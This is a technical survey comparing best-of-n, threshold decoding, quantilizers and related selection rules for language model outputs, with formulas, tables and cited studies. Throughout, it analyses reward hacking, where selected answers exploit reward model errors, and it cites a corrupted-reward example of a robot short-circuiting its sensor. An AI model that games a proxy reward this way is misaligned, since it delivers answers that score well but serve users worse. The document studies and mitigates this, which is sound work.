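Research on satisficing bandits examines aspiration levels that are too high. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. Reverdy and colleagues note that a learner can never be satisfied if the level is above the best option's average reward. If the level is between the averages of the best and second-best options, only the best option qualifies, so satisficing is the same as maximizing.

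Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule that gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and always picks the option with the highest value. If one option beats the level, its value is positive and grows with use, so the learner stays with it. If every option falls short, all values are negative, and those of rarely tried options are closer to zero. The learner then keeps going back to neglected options.

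If two options pay 0.8 and 0.5 on average and the aspiration level is 1.0, the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5. The values balance when the learner picks the better option five times in seven, so it keeps picking the worse one two times in seven however much it has learned. With a level of 0.65, it would settle on the better option. Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight options. When the level was fixed at 1.0, the highest possible reward, losses relative to the best option grew linearly. Lowering the level in response to the observed rewards reduced these losses.

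In threshold decoding, if the threshold is higher than the score of every correctly scored answer, only overrated answers can pass, as in the earlier example of a threshold calculated from faulty scores. Capping the number of draws makes a bad result less certain. Suppose correctly scored answers never score above 2.5, but the reward model gives 3.6 to one bad answer in 200. With a threshold of 3.0, a cap of 50 draws, and the highest-scoring answer so far as the fallback, the system returns a bad answer 22% of the time, exactly as often as best-of-50.

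Shinriki and colleagues' adjustment can lower the level but never raise it above its starting value. A decoding rule with the same restriction can't turn into a running maximum. Suppose the system in this example lowers its level from 3.0 to 2.0 after ten misses, and one answer in ten is correctly scored and reaches 2.0. It then returns a bad answer about 6% of the time instead of 22%. But it draws only about 13 answers on average, and best-of-13 would also return a bad answer about 6% of the time.

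## How each rule changes which answers come out

Converting each proxy reward to a percentile gives exact formulas for both rules. An answer's percentile u is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that it outscores. If no two answers tie, the percentiles of the base model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses this conversion to study a single number instead of the space of all possible texts.

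Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so converting them to percentiles doesn't change which answer it picks. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the reward model affects the average gold reward of best-of-n only through the average gold reward of the answers at each percentile. The same is true of a threshold set at a percentile. The two rules differ only in how often they return answers from each part of the percentile scale.

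### The two output distributions

Best-of-n returns an answer below percentile u only if all n draws fall below u, which has probability u^n. The derivative, n × u^(n−1), is the density, or how many times as often an answer at that percentile comes out as it would from the base model. With n = 16, the very best-scoring answers come out 16 times as often, and an answer at the median comes out about 1/2,000 as often.

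Beirami and colleagues derive a flat density for threshold decoding, meaning that every passing answer becomes more likely by the same factor. The draws are independent, so the first answer to pass is a random draw from the answers that would pass. If the acceptance rate w is 0.1, every answer in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and every other answer becomes impossible.

The win rate is the chance that the returned answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. An answer at percentile u outscores a fresh one with probability u, so the win rate is also the average percentile returned. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), because its n draws and the opponent's single draw are all equally likely to be the highest. Threshold decoding returns answers spread evenly between percentiles 1 − w and 1, so its win rate is 1 − w/2. These scores come from the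 reward model, so a high win rate means high proxy reward and implies nothing about gold reward.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density over the returned answers. For threshold decoding the density is always 1/w, so the divergence is log(1/w). For best-of-n the divergence is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

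| | Best-of-n | Threshold decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Density at percentile u | n × u^(n−1) | 1/w in the top share w, 0 below it |
| Number of draws | n | 1/w on average |
| Win rate | n/(n + 1) | 1 − w/2 |
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | log(1/w) |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound, as is the win rate in the table. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so however large n becomes, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, and the win rate can't exceed 75%. The formula gives a divergence of 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The error is large for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the same answer keeps coming up, but tiny for long answers,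 because it can't exceed 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer.

### Equal divergence or equal compute

Best-of-16 has a win rate of 94.1% and a KL divergence of 1.84. A threshold rule with the same divergence accepts the top 16.0% of answers and wins 92.0% of the time. A threshold rule that averages 16 draws accepts the top sixteenth of answers and wins 96.9% of the time. These numbers illustrate Beirami and colleagues' general finding that best-of-n gives the better win rate for a given divergence, while threshold decoding raises proxy reward more for a given amount of computing.

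Best-of-n gets a lot of proxy reward for its KL divergence because the weight it gives an answer rises smoothly with the answer's reward. In theory, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward gives the most reward for a given divergence. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to this ideal both in a toy model with three answers and in the limit of many unlikely ones. Threshold decoding gets less reward for the same divergence because it treats an answer that barely passes the same as the best answer available.

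Best-of-n limits compute by fixing the number of samples, so it has to stop even when it hasn't drawn a high-ranking answer. In 36% of batches, best-of-16 draws nothing from the top sixteenth of answers.

### When the highest scores are hacks

Suppose hacks, meaning bad answers that exploit the scorer's errors, fill the top 0.1% of scores on a prompt. Best-of-16 returns a hack whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. A threshold rule accepts any answer in the top fraction w of scores, including the hacks, so 0.001/w of the answers it returns are hacks.

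| Rule | Draws | Win rate | KL divergence | Hacks returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| Threshold, equal KL (w = 0.160) | 6.3 | 92.0% | 1.84 | 0.63% |
| Threshold, equal win rate (w = 2/17) | 8.5 | 94.1% | 2.14 | 0.85% |
| Threshold, equal compute (w = 1/16) | 16 | 96.9% | 2.77 | 1.6% |

When both rules have the same win rate, meaning their answers reach the same average percentile, the threshold rule takes about half as many draws as reward maximization and returns about half as many hacks. This holds for any n as long as hacks stay rare among the returned answers, because the matching threshold takes (n + 1)/2 draws on average, while maximization takes n.

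The threshold rule's advantage comes from excluding low-scoring answers. Best-of-16 returns an answer below the matching threshold, at the 88.2nd percentile, 13.5% of the time, so it has to return more answers from the very top to reach the same average. It returns more answers than the threshold rule above the 95.9th percentile and fewer between the 88.2nd and 95.9th. If the hacks lay between the 90th and 92nd percentiles instead, they would make up 17% of the threshold rule's answers and 7.8% of best-of-16's. The advantage therefore depends on how the scoring errors are distributed.

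The same comparison supports Gao and colleagues' warning about KL divergence. The threshold rule with equal win rate has the higher divergence but returns half as many hacks. This can happen because KL divergence is an average over all the returned answers, so it can stay small even when a few rare answers become much more likely.

To compare gold rewards, suppose a correctly scored answer is worth its percentile and a hack is worth nothing. Best-of-16 then averages 0.925, and the threshold with the same win rate averages 0.933. With the best setting for each rule, best-of-31 reaches 0.938, and a threshold that accepts the top 4.5% reaches 0.955 with about 22 draws. The threshold rule is therefore somewhat better when the errors are at the very top, even if n is well chosen. Finding these settings requires gold rewards.

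Khalaf and colleagues built a similar situation from 60,000 real answers to one prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring few percent, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. As n grew, the average true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell. They also tried soft best-of-n, which picks among the n candidates at random but favours those with higher scores. When the proxy was wrong only in the top 5%, a tuned version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same n, from around n = 50. Ordinary best-of-n would have avoided some of its loss with a smaller n.

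### What happens as computing gets cheaper

At n = 1,024, best-of-n returns a hack 64% of the time. *Whether or Where?* explains that going from n to n + 1 draws mostly replaces answers near percentile 1 − 1/n with higher-scoring ones. For n = 16, this is around the 94th percentile, where the example has no hacks. For n = 1,000, it is the 99.9th, where hacks begin. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise finds that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

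A threshold at w = 2/17 returns a hack 0.85% of the time, however large the budget, but a small fixed n gives the same protection. Best-of-8 returns a hack 0.8% of the time on any hardware, although its win rate is only 88.9%. Tightening the threshold until it averages 1,024 draws is worse than using best-of-1,024, because the acceptance rate falls to just under 0.1% and the rule accepts only hacks.

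A cap on draws makes a threshold rule depend on the budget. With w = 2/17 and at most 16 draws, there is a 13.5% chance that no answer reaches the threshold. If the rule then falls back on the best answer drawn, it returns a hack 0.73% of the time instead of 0.85%, because its fallback answers all come from below the threshold. Raising the cap moves the rate back toward 0.85% but never above it.

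### Threshold decoding as a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the same selection rule for AI agents in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer, which takes a distribution of actions, such as those a human might perform, sorts them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. If the actions are the base model's answers and the utility is the proxy reward, this is threshold decoding with the threshold set at a percentile. The randomness comes from the order in which the base model produces its answers. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing.

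Taylor's main result limits the harm from errors that nobody has identified. Let c(y) be the harm done by answer y, which can be anything from zero up. Threshold decoding makes no answer more than 1/w times as likely as the base model does, so

average harm under the rule ≤ (1/w) × average harm under the base model

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of answers does at most ten times the expected harm of the base model, and one that samples from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. These bounds hold however the harm is spread over the answers. In the hacking example, the harm reaches the bound because every hack scores above the threshold.

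Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee gets a higher expected utility. If a rule made any answer more than 1/w times as likely, a harm that came only from that answer would break the guarantee, so every rule with the guarantee must stay within this limit. A rule gets the most proxy reward within the limit by raising the probability of the top-scoring answers to the maximum and dropping the rest.

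Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Best-of-16 and a threshold that accepts the top sixteenth share a bound of 16 times the base model's harm, and they use the same number of draws on average. The threshold rule has the higher win rate, 96.9% against 94.1%. At equal win rates, it has the lower bound, 8.5 against 16. This reduction in the bound is never much more than a factor of two.

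Sriraman and Block (2026) derive the threshold rule differently in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They maximize proxy reward minus a penalty that applies only where an answer's probability rises above a set multiple of its original value. The solution is again to draw at random from the top-scoring share of answers.

Sriraman and Block's implementation of the rule needs no threshold in advance. The system draws a batch of answers, ranks them and returns one of the top few at random. With 17 draws and a random pick from the top two, the win rate is 91.7%, compared with 94.1% for the exact rule at w = 2/17. With 170 draws and a pick from the top 20, it is 93.9%. Batch sampling takes many more draws than the 8.5 that one-by-one search needs on average, but the system can make them in parallel. But Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the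 dominant method unless users need performance that doesn't fall as the batch grows, because the threshold rule also requires tuning and otherwise performs about the same.

### How far the guarantee reaches

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in a few situations. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The quantilizing agent first explores every situation, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

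Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, high rewards are at least as common as in an even spread, and at most 0.1% of situations have false readings. The best threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of situations pass it, so at most about one in 32 of those has a false reading. An agent that picks at random among those that pass gets an average true reward of at least 0.94, even if the situations with accurate readings only just pass. Under similar assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can get almost no true reward. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if the false readings were scattered at random. It helps because a maximizer seeks the highest reading, where a false one is likely to be.

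The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a distribution based on human behaviour: people may forget to penalize some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. A language model that often produces a harmful answer offers no such assurance, since ten times a large harm may be intolerable. According to MIRI, quantilization is also weak in situations where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

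Quantilizers also give weaker protection when choices repeat. If a system writes a report in ten parts and accepts only the top half of drafts for each part, each selection can at most double a draft's probability, but a particular sequence of ten drafts can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. Choosing the best of 1,024 complete reports has the same limit. The limit of two for each part therefore gives little protection against harm that comes from how the parts combine.

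### Raw thresholds press hardest on hard prompts

The quantilizer guarantee assumes that w is the same on every prompt. With a raw-score threshold, w depends on the prompt, as Beirami and colleagues' notation shows. Selection pressure, measured by log(1/w), is then stronger on prompts where good scores are rarer.

Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard. Half of the answers to easy prompts reach the threshold, compared with 1% of the answers to hard prompts. For both kinds of prompt, 0.1% of all answers are hacks that reach the threshold.

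| Prompts | Acceptance rate | Average draws | KL divergence | Hacks returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.2% |
| Hard (10%) | 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 10% |
| All | | 11.8 | 1.1 | 1.2% |

Best-of-12 and a percentile threshold averaging 11.8 draws would also return hacks 1.2% of the time, using about as much compute as the raw threshold. But their hacks would be spread evenly across prompts, while 85% of the raw threshold's hacks fall on hard prompts. Users with hard questions are probably the least able to recognize a bad answer.

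A cap on draws removes most of this extra risk. With at most 20 draws, a hard prompt yields a passing answer only 18% of the time, and the rule returns a hack 1.8% of the time, slightly less than best-of-20. If the fallback is to abstain, 82% of these prompts get no answer. The raw threshold then leads to abstention when good scores are scarce, which a percentile threshold can't do. It also saves draws on easy prompts, where a percentile threshold would keep rejecting answers that are good enough.

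An engineer can monitor the pressure without knowing w. Beirami and colleagues show that if the rule accepts draw M, then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. The estimate is zero when the first draw passes, 1.5 when the third does and about 5.2 when the hundredth does. The estimate from a single run is noisy, but an engineer could average over many prompts to see whether a raw threshold had become too strict for some kinds of question.

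### Accepting only a band of scores

If the worst errors score highest, a system could also reject answers that score too high. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, asks why a quantilizer shouldn't sample only between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the hacking example, this band would return no hacks, and its win rate would be 94.5% with an average of 11 draws. A threshold at the 90th percentile would have a win rate of 95% with an average of 10 draws, but would return a hack 1% of the time.

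The band avoids hacks with little loss only if we know where the hacks score. If they fill the top 5% of scores instead of the top 0.1%, they make up 44% of the answers in the band, only slightly less than the 50% under the plain threshold. If they all lie between the 95th and 96th percentiles, the band returns them 11% of the time and the plain threshold 10%, because removing the top scores makes each remaining answer more likely. The band still limits harm, but to 11 times the base model's harm instead of 10.

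The upper limit is also hard to locate. In 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that no answer exceeds the 99th percentile, in which case a system that used the highest of the 100 scores as its limit would set the limit too low.

One contributor to the LessWrong discussion describes the plain quantilizer as a worst-case rule for a designer who knows only that proxy and true utility are close on average over the base distribution. If the designer has reason to think the proxy gets worse quickly near the top, cutting off the top can be better. A designer who knew the full distributions of true utility and error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action there instead of randomizing, though the contributor warns that small mistakes about those distributions can change the result a lot.

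Another contributor thinks a band is reasonable for routine tasks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough and the extreme actions are the dangerous ones. A band works much less well for a task like curing cancer, because success requires something the base distribution rarely produces. If one answer in a thousand solves a difficult problem and the reward model correctly ranks it first, a band that stops at the 99th percentile will never return it.

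## Theorems about selecting with an imperfect reward model

The examples so far used assumed scores for the hacks. Theorems about imperfect reward models apply to whole classes of scoring error, and they help distinguish errors that only make selection less effective from errors that make stronger selection harmful.

### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described a bias they named the optimizer's curse. Even when each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated, so it usually turns out worse than expected.

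Thresholds share this bias. Suppose an answer's proxy reward is S = V + X, where V is its gold reward and X is an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to a high score:

E[V | S] = E[X | S] = S/2

Whichever rule picks the answer, half of its average score is error.

| Rule | Draws | Average score | Average error | Average gold reward |
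|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Threshold, equal win rate | 8.5 | 2.37 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Threshold, equal average score | 10.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Threshold, equal compute | 16 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The threshold with an equal win rate has a smaller error only because its average score is lower. When the average scores match, the two rules return equally good answers, and the threshold rule just needs fewer draws. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* even uses a threshold on the proxy as its general model of selection. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

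When errors are normally distributed, more selection never lowers expected gold reward, because expected gold reward keeps rising with the score. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, an extra point of score would add only a tenth of a point of quality on average, but more selection would still help. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward a typical value. In this example, that means halving every score, which corrects the predicted quality but leaves the ranking unchanged.

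### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome can be much worse when errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

Suppose half of a base model's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The table compares normally distributed reward model errors with heavy-tailed errors that are never negative and exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)³.

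| Threshold | Good answers, normal errors | Average draws | Good answers, heavy-tailed errors | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 3 | 89% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 87% | 11 | 77% | 12 |
| 3 | 94% | 83 | 70% | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 1,450 | 66% | 85 |

To reach a score of 4, a bad answer needs an error of 4 and a good answer needs an error of 3. With normal errors, the larger error is 43 times rarer. With the heavy-tailed errors, the larger error is only about twice as rare, so passing the threshold is weak evidence that an answer is good. At a threshold of 100, good answers make up 51% of those returned, compared with 50% for the base model.

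Kwa and colleagues prove two general results of this kind, both for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average gold reward of answers above the threshold falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average gold reward of these answers grows without limit.

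Both results describe threshold decoding with a raw-score threshold and no cap on draws. The paper notes that this setup could model a satisficing agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. In this setting, a threshold gives no protection if it rises without limit.

The results also apply to best-of-n. Given the second-highest of the n scores, the winner is a random draw from the answers that score higher. Best-of-n therefore works like threshold decoding with a random threshold that rises as n grows.

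A fixed percentile threshold works better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post, points out that limiting how much more likely any action can become, as a quantilizer does, still leaves a gain in true utility under heavy-tailed errors. A limit on KL divergence does not guarantee one. In the example above, a rule could return an answer scoring over 1,000 0.5% of the time and otherwise behave almost like the base model. This would raise the average proxy reward by more than five points at a KL divergence of only 0.07.

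### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling. The scores were approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy upper tail. They also used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The scores from the smaller model were roughly normal, but the shape of the distribution from Starling was ambiguous.

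They then ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. Returning that text 1% of the time would raise average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. A threshold with the same divergence would accept about one answer in 630,000 and raise average reward far more.

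Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which should rule out a decline if the errors are independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues observed declines. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, for example because the features that produce large errors also make answers worse.

They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get correct scores. Very high scores then come mostly from mediocre answers. The average quality of passing answers falls from 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to 0.32 at a threshold of 4. (The paper says it approaches 0 as the threshold rises further. It actually climbs back toward 1, but it doesn't grow without limit as it would with independent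 errors.)

### When best-of-n must reach a peak

Khalaf and colleagues ask when an engineer should stop increasing n. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the level of selection pressure beyond which average gold reward falls. For best-of-n, this is a number of draws, such as n = 31, unlike the threshold in threshold decoding, which is a score.

Suppose gold reward rises with the proxy percentile up to some point and then falls. As n grows, the average gold reward of best-of-n can have only one peak. If the average is higher with two draws than with one, it must rise and later fall.

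Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded gold reward, but it fails for some. Suppose, for example, that gold reward at percentile u is 6u − 10.5u² + 5.3u³. It rises until the 42nd percentile, falls until the 90th and then rises slightly. The average gold reward of best-of-n is 0.825 at n = 1, 0.870 at n = 2 and 0.778 at n = 20, then rises toward 0.800. An engineer who saw this recovery might wrongly conclude that larger batches were safe.

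Best-of-n can only change selection pressure in whole steps, and the step from one draw to two is large. Best-of-Poisson lets the engineer vary it continuously by setting a parameter μ to any positive value. For each prompt, the system picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, draws that many answers and returns the highest scorer. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the result is very close to exponential weighting, which gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. At equal proxy reward, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of exponential weighting.

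Best-of-Poisson isn't a defense in itself. To match the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16, it needs about 17 draws on average and makes the very top answers about 17 times as likely.

### Tuning with gold rewards

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and gold rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles and looks for the setting at which more pressure would neither raise nor lower average gold reward. For best-of-n, with g(u) for the average gold reward at percentile u, that is the n that solves

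∫ g(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The equation holds when the gold reward that more pressure gains at high percentiles (above about the 94th at n = 16) equals the gold reward that it loses below them.

Engineers need gold rewards only for this one-time calibration, so they could get them from a strong language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The sample also has to include enough high-scoring answers, because with n = 16, half of the returned answers score in the top 4.2%.

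Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, all generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The gold reward was the score from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and evaluated them on 800 prompts. Where hacking occurred, the gold reward peaked for both best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

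A later study suggests that calibration can use far fewer prompts. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combined the scores of several models and chose the weights using 200 examples with known answers. On 4,041 other science questions with pictures, they paired a model that answered 63.4% correctly with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could vary. A version they describe as essentially HedgeTune gave the proxy no weight once its accuracy fell to 40%. Their full method allowed negative weights, so a high score from a very bad proxy could count against an answer.

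They also combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, again calibrating on 200 problems. As the number of samples grew, accuracy improved more steadily than with best-of-n, except when the strongest of the four models wrote the answers. In that case, all methods finished within a few percentage points of each other. In both tests a program could check each answer, so gold rewards cost much less than they would for essays or advice.

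### Does tuning n remove the case for a threshold?

Best-of-n works like a percentile threshold chosen at random, so its average gold reward is a weighted average of what different fixed thresholds achieve. Some fixed threshold must therefore do at least as well as best-of-n, even if an engineer can find the best n. The same argument covers best-of-Poisson and any other rule that never gives a higher-scoring answer less weight than a lower-scoring one.

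HedgeTune's data would be enough to find this threshold. The engineer would sort the labelled answers by proxy percentile and calculate the average gold reward above each level. If this average peaks at an interior level and gold reward changes smoothly there, answers that barely pass have the same average gold reward as all passing answers. In the earlier example with hacks in the top 0.1%, this condition gives the threshold that accepts the top 4.5%, which did better than the best n.

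The advantage in this example is small, and the argument leaves open how many draws the best threshold needs. The optimizer's curse also applies at this stage, because the setting with the highest estimated gold reward probably ranks first partly because of noise in the calibration data. With few gold labels, a tuned n could easily do better in practice than a badly estimated threshold.

### Coverage and regret

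Huang and colleagues use only the reward model's mean squared error ε² over the base model's answers and make no assumption about how the errors are distributed. They measure regret, which is how much less gold reward a rule gets than a better rule chosen for comparison.

The bounds depend on coverage, C. For each answer the better rule returns, we divide the rule's probability of returning it by the base model's probability of writing it, and C is the average of these ratios. A large C means the base model rarely writes the answers we want. If the better rule returns one of the base model's correct answers at random, and 1% of the base model's answers are correct, C is 100.

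The analysis rests on an inequality that applies to every selection rule:

average size of the error in returned answers ≤ √(C × ε²)

Here C is the coverage of the rule itself, which is 1/w for threshold decoding and n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n. At a win rate of 94.1%, C is 8.5 for the threshold and 8.3 for best-of-n, so this bound gives the threshold no advantage. This bound depends on the average increase in an answer's probability, whereas the quantilizer bound depends on the largest increase and therefore favoured the threshold by almost a factor of two.

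No method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √(C × ε²), where C is now the value for the better rule. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.025. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the regret of best-of-n that has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to C/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as √(n × ε²), because more draws also expose the selection to more of the scorer's errors.

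With the best n, the bound is about (C × ε²)^(1/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example, this is 0.22, compared with √(C × ε²) = 0.1 for the best possible method. They also prove that in the worst case no choice of n achieves the better rate. Best-of-n achieves that rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, if coverage is defined as the better rule's largest increase in any answer's probability instead of its average increase.

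The same inequality gives a guarantee for thresholds. Suppose again that the better rule returns a random correct answer, so it raises no answer's probability more than 100-fold. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, a threshold that accepts the top 1% earns at least as much proxy reward as this rule. The threshold can earn less gold reward than the rule only if the scorer underrates the correct answers or overrates the accepted ones. Each error averages at most √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, so the regret is at most 0.2. Because the threshold stays at the top 1%, the guarantee still holds when more compute is available.

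### A gradual cutoff

Huang and colleagues designed a rule named InferenceTimePessimism to reach the best possible rate. It approximately maximizes average proxy reward minus a penalty of β times the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals (C − 1)/2 for a rule with coverage C. The penalty grows quickly when a rule makes rare answers much more likely, and the reward model is least reliable on those answers.

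The rule uses rejection sampling, drawing answers and accepting each one with a probability that depends on its score. An answer with score s has no chance of being accepted below the cutoff λ and a chance of (s − λ)/(R − λ) above it, where R is the highest possible score. The rule almost always rejects an answer just above the cutoff, which a hard threshold would accept, and it is certain to accept only an answer that scores R.

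The system sets the cutoff λ from a batch of scores s so that E[max(s − λ, 0)] = β. This is the reservation-value equation from search theory, with β in place of the cost of a draw. But β is a chosen level of caution, so it doesn't have to fall when computing gets cheaper.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and hacks fill the top 0.1%. The table compares three rules that all return an average score of 0.95.

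| Rule | Average draws | Increase in probability at the top | Coverage | Hacks returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 19 times | 9.8 | 1.9% |
| Gradual cutoff from 0.85 | 13.3 | 13.3 times | 8.9 | 1.3% |
| Hard threshold at 0.90 | 10 | 10 times | 10 | 1.0% |

The gradual cutoff has the lowest coverage and so the strongest guarantee when we know only the mean squared error. The hard threshold is better when the errors are concentrated at the very top.

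With the gradual cutoff, the chance of accepting an answer also depends on how far its score exceeds the cutoff, which matters when overrated answers score far above the rest. In the search-theory example, 1% of answers score 3 but are worth only 0.2. With C = 10 and β = √(ε²/C), the form the theorem recommends, the cutoff is about 0.64. The rule then accepts every answer that scores 3 but only 11% of those that score 0.9. As a result, 27% of the answers it returns are overrated, compared with 2.7% for a hard threshold at 0.64.

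### Pessimism against best-of-n

Huang and colleagues tested the rule with several base models, including Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They generated 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled from these. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to single draws, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-8,192.

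| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than the base model. But the researchers chose the best β for each comparison and fixed n at 8,192, so the table compares a tuned rule with an untuned one. They suspect that a gradual cutoff adds little on these tasks because answers are either right or wrong. In that case, the average and largest increases in probability are the same for the ideal rule, and in theory a well-tuned n is already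 close to optimal.

When the pessimistic rule accepted nothing within its budget, the experiments used best-of-n, whereas the rule analysed in the theorem returns one more ordinary draw. The study included no hard threshold.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced soft best-of-n, the randomized version of best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues tuned. It picks one of the n candidates at random, each with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the candidate's score and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes best-of-n. As T grows, the candidates' chances become equal, which gives an ordinary draw from the base model.

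For a fixed temperature T, the output distribution approaches exponential weighting as the number of draws n grows. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. At T = 0.25, 1,000 draws give a bound of 0.013. At T = 0.1, the same bound would take more than 400,000 draws, so the guarantee is of little use when the rule is nearly as greedy as best-of-n.

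Soft best-of-n, like a percentile threshold, limits how likely a hack becomes as the budget grows. When scores are percentiles, the win rate is 94.1% and there are many draws, it returns hacks from the top 0.1% about 1.7% of the time. This is about as often as best-of-16 does and twice as often as the threshold with the same win rate.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive regret bounds for both versions, with proxy and gold rewards converted to percentiles. The bound for soft best-of-n uses an error measure that runs from the mean squared error to the largest squared error as selection gets greedier:

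(1/β) log E[e^(β × squared error)]

Here β is 1/T, and the average is over the base model's answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a squared error of 1 and the rest have none. The measure is 0.001 near β = 0 and 0.013 at β = 4, and as β grows it approaches 1, its value for best-of-n. Softening also adds a term to the bound because the rule sometimes passes over the best candidate. The bound for soft best-of-n is smaller than the bound for best-of-n when this added term is less than the reduction in the error term, which can happen when only a few answers have large errors.

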